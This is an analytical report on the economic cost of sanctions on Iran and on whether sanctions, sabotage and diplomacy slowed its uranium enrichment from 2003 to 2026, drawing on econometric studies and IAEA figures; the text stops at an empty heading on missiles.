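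The index reaches its maximum of 1 at the end of 2011, when the UN, the United States and the European Union were all sanctioning Iran. It rose to 0.82 after President Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018. The median for 1989 to 2020 is 0.16. To turn the index into a loss of output, they estimated an equation of this form:

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \lambda\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \psi\,s_{t-1} + \text{controls} + u_t$$

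Here $\Delta y_t$ is the growth of Iranian output in quarter $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is the index in the previous quarter, and $u_t$ is the growth the equation doesn't explain. The controls include foreign conditions such as world growth. Growth in one quarter also affects growth in the next, so the full effect of a lasting one-unit rise in the index is $\psi/(1-\lambda)$. They estimated this at −0.031. At the median index value of 0.16, sanctions therefore reduced annual output growth by about $0.031 \times 0.16 \times 4 \approx 0.02$, or 2 percentage points. The mean value of 0.24 would give 3 percentage points, but they preferred the median because a few extreme quarters pull up the mean.

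Iran's economy actually grew by about 3 per cent a year. In the version they published in 2023, which covers 1989 to 2019, they concluded that it could have grown by 4 to 5 per cent without sanctions. A difference of one or two points becomes large over 30 years:

$$\left(\frac{1.04}{1.03}\right)^{30} \approx 1.34 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{1.05}{1.03}\right)^{30} \approx 1.78$$

Without sanctions, the economy would have ended the period between about a third and 78 per cent larger. The statistical uncertainty is wider than that range suggests. The −0.031 estimate has a standard error of 0.013, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the annual loss at the median runs from about 0.35 to 3.6 percentage points of growth. Compounded over 30 years, the low end implies an economy 11 per cent larger and the high end one nearly three times as large. The high end is hard to believe because Iran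 would have had to grow by more than 6.5 per cent a year for three decades. Indonesia, South Korea, Thailand and Turkey, which Laudati and Pesaran used as a check, averaged 4.4 per cent.

The index measures how much newspapers write about sanctions, and they write more during a crisis with Iran. A crisis can frighten investors by itself, so the index may partly reflect fear of war. Laudati and Pesaran compared the index with the number of Iranian parties on the US Treasury's sanctions lists since 2006 and found a correlation of only 0.38. They also left out Persian-language newspapers, partly because they thought too few had covered sanctions reliably since the revolution.

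Iran had a currency crisis under each of its four presidents between 1989 and 2021, but the study traced only the last two directly to tighter sanctions. Prices rose by 14.5 per cent a year under President Khatami, from 1997 to 2005, even though sanctions were light. Long-lasting sanctions seem to matter far more than a single new round. In the study's 2021 version, a one-quarter jump in sanctions explained about 5 per cent of the unpredictable variation in growth. In the published version, two years of continuous sanctions could explain up to 60 per cent, with other shocks held fixed.

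### Building a synthetic Iran

Other researchers have used the synthetic control method. They take a weighted average of countries that faced no comparable sanctions and choose the weights so that the average matches Iran as closely as possible before the sanctions began. They then keep the weights fixed and let the average run on. The loss in year $t$ is the gap between this "synthetic Iran" and the real one:

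$$\text{loss}_t = \sum_j w_j\,Y_{j,t} \; - \; Y_{\text{Iran},t}$$

where $Y$ is GDP and $w_j$ is the weight of country $j$. According to the survey *Understanding Economic Sanctions on Iran* (2023), the method depends on two assumptions. Sanctions must have had no effect before the chosen starting date, and the comparison countries must not have suffered a similar shock of their own.

The survey describes Gharehgozli (2017) as the first study to apply the method to sanctions on Iran. It compared Iran with a synthetic counterpart built from a mixture of Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Algeria, Saudi Arabia and China, and found that Iran's GDP was 12 per cent lower after one year of the tighter sanctions and 17.3 per cent lower by 2014. Ghomi (2022) used a different mixture and found similar gaps of 12.5 per cent in the first year and just over 19 per cent by the end of 2015. The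 gap was still 5 per cent in 2017, after the nuclear deal had lifted many of the sanctions.

The newspaper index produces nearly the same estimate for this period. It averaged 0.48 from 2012 to 2014, three times its long-run median. Applying Laudati and Pesaran's coefficient gives a loss of about 6 per cent a year, which would leave GDP about 16 per cent lower after three years. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods use quite different information. However, both would count the effects of anything else that went wrong in Iran in those years as effects of sanctions. For example, the government had cut subsidies in December 2010, sharply raising fuel and bread prices, and comparing Iran with a mixture of other countries cannot separate the effect of those cuts from that of sanctions.

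Ghomi's comparison countries may also bias the estimate. They include Greece, which was in a depression, and Sudan, which was itself under US sanctions and lost most of its oil when South Sudan became independent in 2011. If these countries carry much weight, synthetic Iran grew too slowly and the true loss was larger than estimated. Saudi Arabia, which is in both mixtures, could make the estimated loss too large, because it stood to gain customers when Iranian oil left the market.

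Estimates for longer periods are higher and less certain. *Does The Trillion-Dollar Cost of Sanctions Matter for Iranian Economic Development?* (Zamani, 2024), which Iran's chamber of commerce helped to fund, puts the loss from 2011 to 2022 at $1.2 trillion in 2015 prices, or about 23 per cent of the country's economic capacity. An earlier study by Eisazadeh and colleagues, which Zamani cites, estimated 34 per cent for 2010 to 2020, but it built synthetic Iran from Mexico and Turkey alone. Zamani reasonably objects that Mexico has little in common with Iran.

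Zamani estimates that Iran's average annual loss rose from $84 billion under President Obama to $113 billion under Trump and $126 billion under President Biden, and he concludes that the cost of sanctions has increased over time. But his synthetic Iran grows every year, so the gap in dollars would widen even if the 2012 sanctions had caused a single permanent drop in the real economy and no new sanctions had followed. He cross-checked his total against three simpler scenarios, such as Iran continuing at its average performance of 1990 to 2010, and got losses of between $1.19 trillion and $1.53 trillion. He attributes the whole shortfall to sanctions in these scenarios too, so they can't test whether that attribution is right.

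On this evidence, sanctions had probably cost Iran between a tenth and a fifth of its GDP by 2015. Three estimates directly support the upper part of that range, and the lower part allows for the effects of domestic problems that those estimates may include. Estimates that run to 2022 also include the effects of the pandemic and seven more years of government decisions, some of which were responses to sanctions.

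### Oil, the rial and prices since snapback

The return of UN sanctions in September 2025 might have provided a new test of their effect, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran only five months later, on 28 February 2026. Their strikes in June 2025 had also disrupted the months before sanctions returned.

Iran's economy was already deteriorating in the months between snapback and the war. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's annual inflation climbs to 40.4% in November as food costs bite* (2025) reported that annual inflation, which Iran's statistical centre calculates as a twelve-month average, rose 1.5 points in a month. The minimum wage fell from about $180 a month to roughly $100 over 2025, according to *The Year in Review* by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to the Iranian government. Most of that fall came from the exchange rate.

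Iran was exporting about 2 million barrels of oil a day, mostly to China, before the US Navy began its blockade in April 2026, according to Brooks (2026) in *The US Blockade of Iran Holds*. UN sanctions, US secondary sanctions and FATF countermeasures were all in force at the time. Iran had to sell at a discount, and small independent refineries in China were keen buyers, so sanctions reduced what Iran earned on each barrel more than the number of barrels it sold.

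The naval blockade stopped most of Iran's oil exports within a few months, which two decades of financial pressure had not done. Tankers loaded no Iranian crude in September or October 2026, according to the Bloomberg tracking data in gCaptain's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026), and only 200,000 to 300,000 barrels a day were reaching the market, through Iraq. At an illustrative price of $60 a barrel, 2 million barrels a day would bring in about $44 billion a year, and 250,000 would bring in about $5.5 billion.

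The rial also fell past 3 million to the dollar on 29 November 2026, from about 1.15 million a year earlier and about 40,000 before the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, according to Li's Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, *伊朗货币里亚尔汇率再创新低* (2026). Prices in October were 88.7 per cent higher than a year before, and food prices 112.6 per cent higher, according to official figures in Charter'97's *The Iranian Rial Has Hit A New All-time Low* (2026). Inflation averaged 76.8 per cent over twelve months, nearly double the 40.4 per cent of November 2025.

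Explanations for these figures differ widely. Al-Monitor's *Iran's rial hits record low as inflation tops 85%* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credited the American pressure campaign with the rial's fall. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Rial Falls to Near 3 Million to US Dollar* (2026) attributed the surge in inflation to the war. An economic analyst cited by Li blamed the war, sanctions and a government that prints money to cover its deficit. The analyst's explanation fits best with Laudati and Pesaran's history of Iranian inflation, but nobody can yet say how much each cause contributed.

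War damage and sanctions losses will be hard to separate even with better data, because each makes the other worse. Suppose a strike damages a petrochemical plant, the owner can't pay a foreign supplier for replacement parts, and the blockade would have kept the product in port anyway. Removing any one of these obstacles might not restore any sales, so there is no correct way to divide the loss among them. Synthetic control will also work badly for 2026, because the disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz has also hit Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were among the most useful comparison countries. A newspaper index would be hard to interpret too, since nearly every article about sanctions on Iran is now also about the war.

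### FATF's share of the loss

None of these estimates shows how much of the loss FATF caused. Laudati and Pesaran counted articles about sanctions in general, so a FATF statement would move their index only if newspapers reported it as sanctions news. The synthetic-control studies date the shock to 2011, when FATF was already calling for countermeasures, so any effect of the countermeasures falls partly in the pre-shock period that the researchers used to choose their weights. After the shock, FATF's call overlapped with the EU oil embargo, new American banking sanctions and the disconnection of Iranian banks from SWIFT.

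The overlap between American sanctions and FATF's countermeasures also means that FATF's share of the loss depends on which is counted first. A bank that faces an American fine for handling an Iranian payment will refuse it whatever FATF recommends, so if the sanctions are counted first, FATF may add almost no further loss. Counting the countermeasures first might attribute a substantial loss to them and less to the sanctions.

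Some economists have tried to separate the effects of banking sanctions from those of oil sanctions. They used computable general equilibrium models, which describe a whole economy in equations and calculate how prices, output and trade would settle after a shock. According to *Understanding Economic Sanctions on Iran*, Khabbazan and Farzanegan (2016) found that banking sanctions would reduce Iran's GDP by between 2.25 and 14.09 per cent, depending on their severity. With a related model, Farzanegan, Khabbazan and Sadeghi (2016) put the effect of a European and Japanese oil embargo at 2.2 per cent. This suggests that cutting off payments can do more damage than losing some oil customers, which is plausible because an exporter can look for another buyer, but every buyer has to pay somehow. But the researchers chose the size of the shocks, so these models can estimate what would happen if banks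 refused a given share of Iran's business, but not how many banks refused or why.

### What happened to military spending

The Iranian state relies heavily on oil, so sanctions can reduce its revenue by more than they reduce national income. Gharibnavaz and Waschik (2018) simulated the sanctions with another general equilibrium model and found that the government's real revenue fell by 40 to 50 per cent, while the population's overall welfare fell by about 15 per cent.

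Several studies indicate that sanctions cut Iran's military spending. Dizaji and Farzanegan (2021) ran a regression on annual data from 1960 to 2017 to estimate how military spending changed with the type and intensity of sanctions, accounting for past spending. Spending fell more when sanctions were more intense. Multilateral sanctions, in which other countries joined the United States, reduced spending by a statistically significant amount in both the short and the long run.

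Farzanegan (2022) got a similar result using a synthetic Iran for military spending, estimating that sanctions reduced it by $117 per person a year from 2013 to 2015, or $9 billion a year for a population of about 77 million. Zamani cites a related estimate, produced with Farzanegan, that military spending per person fell by about 54 per cent in roughly the same years. GDP was then 17 to 19 per cent below its synthetic level. If these figures are even roughly right, military spending fell by a larger share than national income, the opposite of what one would expect from a government that put its military first.

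Farzanegan (2011), an older study using data from 1959 to 2007, also found that military spending responded significantly to falls in oil revenue, while other spending did not. Cutting schools or food subsidies risks unrest, but a government can put off buying aircraft for a few years with little public notice.

McDonald and Reitano (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *Sanction Failure*. According to their university's press release, *Study: Sanctions boost foreign military more than they hurt economy* (Shipman, 2016), they argued that a country under sanctions prepares for a possible attack by recruiting more troops and buying or making more weapons, and that this extra spending supports the economy. Using Iranian data from the 1950s onward, they concluded that the boost from military spending outweighed the harm from sanctions and that Iran's economy improved after sanctions began.

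In Dizaji and Farzanegan's theory, sanctions have two opposing effects on military spending. The income effect leaves the government with less to spend, while the security effect makes it feel more threatened, so it spends a larger share on defence. Military spending rises if the security effect is stronger. They found that the income effect was stronger for Iran under multilateral sanctions.

Their evidence is also better suited to the years that matter here. McDonald and Reitano treat Iran as under sanctions from 1979, but Iraq invaded in 1980, and a country fighting for its survival will spend heavily on its army with or without sanctions. McDonald and Reitano's claim that the economy improved is also hard to square with Laudati and Pesaran's figures, which show output shrinking by 1.6 per cent a year between 1979 and 1989. McDonald is right that Washington did not first impose sanctions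 because of the nuclear programme, but the multilateral sanctions that began in 2006 did concern it. A study that treats four decades of very different measures as one event provides little evidence about the effect of those later sanctions.

A fall in military spending doesn't show that the nuclear programme lost money. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, a civilian body, runs the enrichment plants, so much of the nuclear budget is probably outside the military figures. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls Iran's missiles, owns businesses whose profits may never appear in a budget. High inflation can also quickly reduce the real value of an army's wage bill in rials, even if the army dismisses nobody. The studies show that sanctions reduced the defence budget as a whole, which includes some missile work, but they can't show which programmes lost money.

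### Firms tied to the Revolutionary Guard and the Supreme Leader

Sanctions can also put pressure on the people who decide nuclear policy, even if the programme's own funds are unaffected. *On Target?* (Draca, Garred and colleagues, 2022) used share prices to look for this pressure. It identified companies on the Tehran Stock Exchange that were at least partly owned by the IRGC or Setad, a conglomerate controlled by Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. These holdings made up about 10 per cent of the exchange's total value. If sanctions were hurting the companies, their shares should have risen when sanctions relief became more likely.

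The researchers' clearest test was the November 2013 breakthrough in the Geneva nuclear talks. Much of the news arrived while the exchange was closed for the weekend, so investors had to react to it all at once when trading resumed. Over two days, the breakthrough raised returns on the companies tied to the IRGC and Setad by 3.8 percentage points, more than it raised returns on other companies, adding about $465 million to the value of the two organisations' holdings.

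Draca and colleagues then measured daily news coverage of the negotiations from 2012 to 2015 and found the same pattern. When Trump unexpectedly won the 2016 election, which put the deal in doubt, shares in the companies with IRGC or Setad ties fell more than others. Investors might have been reacting to the risk of war rather than to sanctions, so the researchers checked the odds of an attack on Iran on a political betting market. Both groups of shares moved with those odds, but the companies with IRGC or Setad ties were no more sensitive to them than the rest. Shares in foreign arms manufacturers did not move with news of the talks.

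Draca and colleagues' model shows why it matters who bears the loss. The elite gives up a policy when

$$\alpha\,y_p + y_o \;\geq\; b_p$$

where $b_p$ is what the policy is worth to the elite, $y_p$ is the income that sanctions take from the elite, $y_o$ is the income they take from everyone else, and $\alpha$ is the extra weight the elite gives to its own income. Suppose the policy is worth $10 billion and $\alpha$ is 5. Sanctions that fall entirely on the elite need to cost Iran only $2 billion. If the elite bears a tenth of the loss, the total has to be about $7.1 billion. The Geneva results are somewhere between these extremes, as the whole market gained from the prospect of relief and the companies with elite owners gained most.

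This counts against the common view that sanctions enrich the IRGC by removing its competitors. Laudati and Pesaran suggested that the IRGC had been a major beneficiary of sanctions, and cited estimates that it controls between 10 and 30 per cent of the economy. Both could be true, since the exchange lists only part of the IRGC's business and doesn't cover smuggling. But the listed part stood to gain from a deal. The researchers say they can't tell whether this influenced anyone's decision to negotiate. Their result supports the idea that sanctions gave Iran's leaders a reason to bargain, but it isn't evidence about whether the nuclear programme ran short of money.

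### Why a small programme is easy to protect

Published estimates of what Iran's nuclear programme cost mostly measure something other than its budget. *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (Vaez and Sadjadpour 2013), a Carnegie Endowment report, puts the cost of the Bushehr power reactor at about $11 billion and the cost of the whole programme at well over $100 billion. The larger figure consists mainly of oil revenue and foreign investment that Iran lost because of the dispute, so it is a good measure of what the policy cost the country but not of what the government spent on the programme. Bushehr is a power station, and most of its cost is little help in estimating the cost of enrichment. Iran's published budgets contain no line for a bomb, because Iran denies that it is seeking one.

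An invented example shows why the size of the budget matters. Suppose a government's revenue falls 30 per cent, from $60 billion to $42 billion, and it refuses to cut a nuclear programme costing $1.2 billion a year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $60 billion | $42 billion | −30% |
| Protected programme | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 0 |
| Programme's share of revenue | 2% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
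| Left for everything else | $58.8 billion | $40.8 billion | −30.6% |

If the government had spread the cuts evenly, every budget would have fallen by 30 per cent. Sparing the programme raises the cut to the other budgets to 30.6 per cent. Ministers would hardly notice the difference, so even a moderate preference for the programme would be enough to protect it.

Protecting the armed forces in the same way would cost far more. If they received $15 billion of the original $60 billion, sparing them would mean cutting everything else by 40 per cent. This may explain how Iran could have cut military spending deeply between 2013 and 2015 and still funded its nuclear work in full, though nobody outside the government knows whether it did.

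A falling currency may even help a weapons programme that does most of its work at home. If a government earns dollars from oil and pays its engineers in rials, each dollar covers more of their wages whenever the rial falls faster than wages rise. Imported equipment gets no cheaper in dollars, and middlemen may charge more to obtain it, so sanctions would mainly affect what the programme has to buy abroad.

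If revenue fell to $6 billion, a much steeper fall than in 2012, the same programme would take 20 per cent of it, and the government would have to make visible cuts elsewhere to protect it. The blockade may be pushing Iran in that direction, although the state can still collect taxes in rials and draw on its reserves. In late November 2026 the central bank governor, Abdolnaser Hemmati, said that Iran had enough hard currency to pay for essential goods and medicines for the next few months, according to Charter'97.

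## Did the pressure slow Iran's nuclear and missile work?

The output of Iran's nuclear programme is much better documented than its finances, and Iran's budgets do not show whether the programme ever ran short of money. Until June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counted Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and weighed the uranium they produced. Researchers can use these figures to compare the pace of the work with the pressure on Iran in each period. Explaining why the pace changed is harder, because sanctions, sabotage, diplomacy and Iran's own decisions often changed together.

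### From 164 centrifuges to 18,000

Iran finished its first cascade, a linked group of 164 centrifuges, at Natanz in October 2003, according to a summary of IAEA reports in The Jewish Press (2013). It then halted enrichment until 2005 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, according to Collina, Davenport and colleagues (2013) in their Arms Control Association briefing book, *Solving the Iranian Nuclear Puzzle*. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran stopped a secret, coordinated weapons programme in 2003, although isolated experiments continued for several years, according to MyJoyOnline. Both halts came before any UN sanctions, though Iran faced the threat of referral to the Security Council and the United States had just invaded Iraq.

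The talks failed and Iran resumed enrichment. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and by October Iran had a second cascade of 164 centrifuges. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December and had added three more rounds by June 2010. Meanwhile, Iran went from 328 centrifuges to about 7,100 in April 2009 and 12,669 in February 2013. By mid-2013 it had over 15,000 at Natanz alone, by Collina and colleagues' count. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* puts the total at all sites in November 2013 at more than 18,000.

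Iran installed about 225 centrifuges a month from October 2006 to April 2009, but only about 120 a month from then until February 2013. The rate then rose to about 390 a month over the next half-year. Monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose throughout, averaging about 145 kg between late 2008 and February 2013 and about 240 kg in the six months after that. Iran also started enriching to almost 20 per cent in February 2010. This caused alarm because, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (2013), a country with a stock of 20 per cent material needs over 90 per cent less time to reach weapons grade than one starting from natural uranium.

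### Limits, American withdrawal and 60 per cent

In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim accord that paused parts of Iran's nuclear programme in return for some sanctions relief. The full deal, reached in July 2015, capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. Under it, Iran put all but 5,060 of its 18,000 centrifuges into storage, according to Iran Watch. Iran also shipped tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia and destroyed the core of a heavy-water reactor, a type that can produce plutonium, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*.

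President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to its nuclear commitments for exactly another year, then began dropping them one at a time from 8 May 2019 and had abandoned them all by 23 February 2021. This chronology comes from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In April 2021 Iran started enriching to 60 per cent. It had 43.1 kg of this material by May 2022, an IAEA figure that the Philos Project (2022), an American advocacy group, cited in a piece on sanctions evasion. In February 2023 a Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in less than two weeks, according to Middle East Policy's *Can the US Shift Toward an Effective Iran Policy?*

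The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. The Associated Press (2025) reported that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The stock had grown by an average of about 11 kg a month since May 2022, but by 32 kg in the last four weeks.

| Date | Main pressure in force | Centrifuges installed | Enriched uranium |
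|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | US sanctions only | 328 | Very little |
| April 2009 | Three rounds of UN sanctions | About 7,100 | 839 kg produced (November 2008) |
| February 2013 | Four UN rounds, US secondary sanctions, EU oil embargo, SWIFT cut-off | 12,669 at Natanz | 8,271 kg produced |
| August 2013 | The same | Over 15,000 at Natanz | 9,704 kg produced |
| 2016 to May 2018 | Broad relief under the deal | 5,060 outside storage | Under the deal's cap |
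| May 2022 | US sanctions | Not given | 43.1 kg at 60% |
| June 2025 | US sanctions | Over 20,000 | 9,875 kg in stock, including 440.9 kg at 60% |
| November 2026 | UN and US sanctions, naval blockade | Unknown | Unknown |

The weights up to 2013 are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes through the centrifuges, and only about two-thirds of that weight is uranium. The later figures count the uranium alone. Of the 9,704 kg of gas that Iran had produced by August 2013, 6,774 kg was still in its low-enriched stock, and that gas contained about 4,600 kg of uranium. Iran's stock in June 2025 was therefore about twice as large as in August 2013, and some of it was much closer to weapons grade.

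### Did Iran run short of parts?

Installation slowed after April 2009, which is the best sign in these figures that something was holding the programme back. Blocked purchases are a plausible cause. In May 2011 the panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions concluded that the sanctions were constraining Iran's purchases for its nuclear and missile programmes "and thus slowing development of these programs". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that favoured combining sanctions with diplomacy, quoted the finding in 2012.

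It also relied heavily on the Institute for Science and International Security (2012), a research group led by the physicist David Albright. The institute argued that Iran still needed foreign suppliers for certain high-strength materials and vacuum equipment for its centrifuges, and that shortages were pushing it towards inferior designs. The institute thought Iran would already have built nuclear weapons if it had not faced sanctions and the other measures against it.

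Iran's slow progress with better centrifuges fits this account. Its standard model, the IR-1, was based on a European design from the 1970s. Engineers began testing single machines of two more advanced models in early 2009, according to Iran Watch, but did not have a full cascade of either until October 2011. They started installing one of the models at the main Natanz plant only in February 2013. By August they had six cascades there, or roughly 1,000 machines, alongside more than 15,000 IR-1s. This gap may well mean that Iran was short of a material the newer model needs. Iran may also just have had trouble with a difficult machine, as engineers elsewhere have had without sanctions.

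Sabotage is the main rival explanation. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, by the Center for American Progress's account. Had Iran kept adding machines at its earlier rate, it would have installed about 4,800 more between April 2009 and February 2013 than it did. The machines that Stuxnet destroyed account directly for only about a fifth of that shortfall. The worm must have cost the programme more than the machines themselves, because engineers had to find out what was breaking them and could no longer trust their equipment. Still, it is hard to get from there to the whole 4,800. (The earlier rate is also a poor baseline, since Iran may never have intended to keep it up.)

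The two explanations also overlap. Replacing 1,000 wrecked centrifuges uses up materials that are hard to import, so sabotage does more damage when procurement denial is working. Saboteurs hit Natanz again in April 2021 but do not seem to have substantially reduced the total number of IR-1s, according to Iran Watch. By then Iran had some 13,000 spare machines stored under the deal. Foreign intelligence agencies had also infiltrated the smuggling networks that supplied the programme. Sending Iran a faulty part through such a network is sabotage, but it works only because Iran can't buy from an ordinary supplier.

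The financial measures are even harder to credit with slowing the work. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012, and the EU's oil embargo began that July. The UN panel and Albright's institute both wrote before these measures had their main effects, so their evidence concerns controls on goods and the earlier, narrower banking restrictions. Once the harshest financial measures had been in force for some months, Iran installed centrifuges three times as fast as before. Iran may have bought the parts for those machines years earlier, so this doesn't prove that the measures had no effect. But anyone who thinks lost income slowed enrichment has to explain why the fastest expansion came when the loss was near its worst.

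Albright's claim that Iran would otherwise have had a bomb by 2012 also assumes that it had decided to build one. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in January 2012 that Iran was keeping open the option of building a bomb and that he did not know whether it would do so. Collina and colleagues likewise described a deliberate build-up of capacity rather than a crash programme, which would have involved expelling the inspectors. Therme, Egeland and Taha (2022), in *Seizing Nuclear Tehran*, question the widespread assumption that Iran is bent on getting the bomb. If Iran was not trying to build one, sanctions may have delayed its ability to do so but could not have delayed an actual bomb project.

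The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2013 that negotiations, sanctions, sabotage and military threats had "at best delayed" Iran's progress. That seems right for procurement denial, which probably held back the advanced centrifuges for a time and had less effect on total output. By June 2025, however, Iran's three enrichment plants held 125 cascades of centrifuges, including three advanced models. Iran did much of this work under severe American sanctions, although the Security Council had by then replaced its own bans with looser controls.

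### A bargaining chip

Some critics of sanctions thought the pressure was speeding up the nuclear programme. In March 2013 Bijan Khajehpour, Reza Marashi and Trita Parsi published a report for the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), based on more than 30 interviews with senior Iranian officials, analysts and businesspeople. They argued that sanctions had left the programme unaffected at best and partly driven it at worst. They reasoned, as quoted in IPS's *Iran's Nuclear Activities Go On Despite Sanctions* (2013), that Western governments were escalating sanctions as a bargaining chip, which gave Iran an incentive to advance its programme "for the same reason". In NIAC's *Why Sanctions On Iran Aren't Working*, Marashi described one part of Iran's response as creating new nuclear facts on the ground.

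Interviews of this kind need some caution because Iranian officials who wanted sanctions lifted had a strong incentive to tell visitors that sanctions were useless or worse. Their "at best" case, in which the programme was entirely unaffected, is also hard to reconcile with the UN panel's findings about procurement.

However, the dates support the idea that Iran used nuclear advances to bargain. It waited exactly a year after the American withdrawal before exceeding the deal's limits, then did so in separate, announced steps. A programme short of money or parts would not have kept to such a schedule. Iran made a similar move on a smaller scale on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets inspectors check its nuclear material. In letters dated that day, Iran told the IAEA that it would open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and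 replace six cascades at Fordow, its underground plant, with better machines.

Iran must have begun planning the enrichment plant before the board voted, though. The vote may have determined when Iran announced the plant, but probably not how quickly Iran had been preparing it. This weakens the bargaining-chip argument generally, because a government can save up advances it would have made anyway and present them as retaliation. The vote was also a diplomatic censure, not a financial measure.

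Critics on the other side attribute the growth after 2021 to a lack of pressure. The Philos Project argued in 2022 that trade with other sanctioned states had left Iran in no hurry to revive the deal. Iran began enriching to 60 per cent after Biden took office and while negotiators were trying to restore the agreement. The decision may have been an attempt to gain leverage in those talks, a response to the sabotage at Natanz a few days earlier, or a sign that Iran no longer feared the consequences. All three probably played some part. The evidence that Iran was bargaining is good enough to reject the idea that more pressure always slows the programme, but not to estimate how many centrifuges Iran built because of sanctions.

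### What brought Iran to the 2015 limits?

The 2015 deal reduced Iran's enrichment capacity far more than anyone claims procurement denial did. Under the deal, Iran put about 13,000 of its 18,000 centrifuges, more than 70 per cent, into storage. If financial pressure helped to bring about the deal, that reduction was probably its largest effect on the programme.

Supporters of sanctions can point to the order of events. Iran's economy shrank in 2012, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to get sanctions lifted. He took office that August, and the interim accord followed three months later. *Are Sanctions On Iran Working*, a Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation paper written before the accord, said Iranian officials had signalled that they could halt the most worrying work but wanted sanctions relief in exchange, which suggests that the sanctions were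 hurting Iran.

Few experts predicted this. The NIAC report judged it "highly unlikely" that Iran would give way, because important figures in the regime were not lobbying for a change of policy. Mark Dubowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which strongly supported sanctions, wrote in June 2012 that there was no evidence so far that even economic warfare would get Supreme Leader Khamenei to make a deal. The NIAC forecast looks poor in hindsight, but it was based partly on the fact that nobody was offering Iran proportionate relief at the time, though that soon changed.

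The other side's demands changed too. In 2005 the Europeans had insisted on a permanent halt to enrichment, and from 2006 the Security Council required Iran to suspend it. In March 2013 Khamenei repeated that any agreement had to recognise Iran's right to enrich for peaceful purposes. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, told IPS that month that sanctions had won few concessions because Iran had little reason to expect much relief. He urged the six powers to offer more and to accept some enrichment. By the end of the year they were negotiating over how much Iran could enrich.

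The two explanations are compatible, and a simple model of the decision shows how. Iran's leaders accept limits when

$$p \times R \;\geq\; C$$

where $R$ is the value to them of sanctions relief, $p$ is the probability they give to the relief arriving and lasting, and $C$ is the value of what they have to give up. Heavier sanctions raise $R$. Accepting some enrichment lowers $C$.

Suppose relief is worth 20 under light sanctions and 50 under heavy ones, $p$ is 0.6, and the leaders would lose 60 by ending enrichment altogether but only 25 by limiting it. Heavy sanctions and a demand for zero enrichment give $0.6 \times 50 = 30$, which is less than 60. Light sanctions and limited enrichment give 12, which is less than 25. Only heavy sanctions and limited enrichment together produce a deal, because 30 is more than 25. In this example, it is meaningless to ask whether sanctions or the concession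 on enrichment was the real cause, because the deal needed both. With other numbers, it might have needed only one.

The historical cases can be sorted in the same way, at the cost of some simplification:

| | Other side sought an end to enrichment | Other side accepted limited enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Light sanctions | 2003–05: temporary halt, then breakdown | Not tried |
| Heavy sanctions | 2010 to early 2013: expansion. 2018–20: a year of compliance, then expansion | 2013–15: deal. 2021–22: talks fail |

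Heavy sanctions failed twice when the other side wanted Iran to end enrichment, so they were not sufficient. Nobody can show they were necessary, because no American government offered Iran a settlement with limited enrichment when sanctions were light. When I invented values for the model, I assumed such an offer would have failed, but a historian could reasonably assume the opposite.

The failure of the 2021–22 talks illustrates how much depends on $p$. The United States had left the first deal while the IAEA was still verifying Iran's compliance, so Iranian leaders had good reason to doubt that relief under a second one would last. If $p$ falls to 0.3 in the example, with the same heavy sanctions and limited demands, Iran's expected benefit is 15 against a cost of 25, and there is no deal. According to an article in Responsible Statecraft, American sanctions had themselves created resistance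 inside Iran to the talks. On balance, sanctions probably made Iran accept deeper limits than it otherwise would have, and the six powers' acceptance of enrichment made an agreement possible.

### Pressure, relief and pressure again

From 2006 to 2025, Iran's nuclear programme grew under sanctions, stayed within limits when sanctions eased, and grew again after the United States restored them. This sequence appears to favour relief, but Iran accepted the limits in exchange for it. Iran's compliance from 2016 to 2018 therefore shows that it kept a bargain while it was getting something in return. It is not evidence that lifting sanctions without conditions would have had the same effect.

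Comparing the two periods of pressure doesn't help much either. Before 2013 the UN, the EU and the United States were acting together, and Iran was still learning to run a large enrichment plant. After 2018 the United States was acting largely alone against a government that had kept its side of a deal. Iran also started the second period with trained engineers and thousands of centrifuges in storage. Its faster progress towards weapons grade after 2019 could therefore reflect what it had learned by 2013 and not any weakness in the later sanctions. (FATF's countermeasures also returned partway through Iran's departure from the deal, in February 2020.)

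*The Interactions Between Global Actions and the Iranian Nuclear Program* (Hoeller 2025), a study for the Moscow-based PIR Center, divides the programme's history into five phases, each with a "hinge point" at which outside pressure and decisions inside Iran combined. This describes the history better than saying that more sanctions led to less enrichment, but it does not make the separate effect of sanctions easier to measure.

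American sanctions caused a deep recession in Iran but did not stop it from building a stockpile of more than 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, starting from none, in about four years. Iran might have produced even more without the sanctions.

### Missiles

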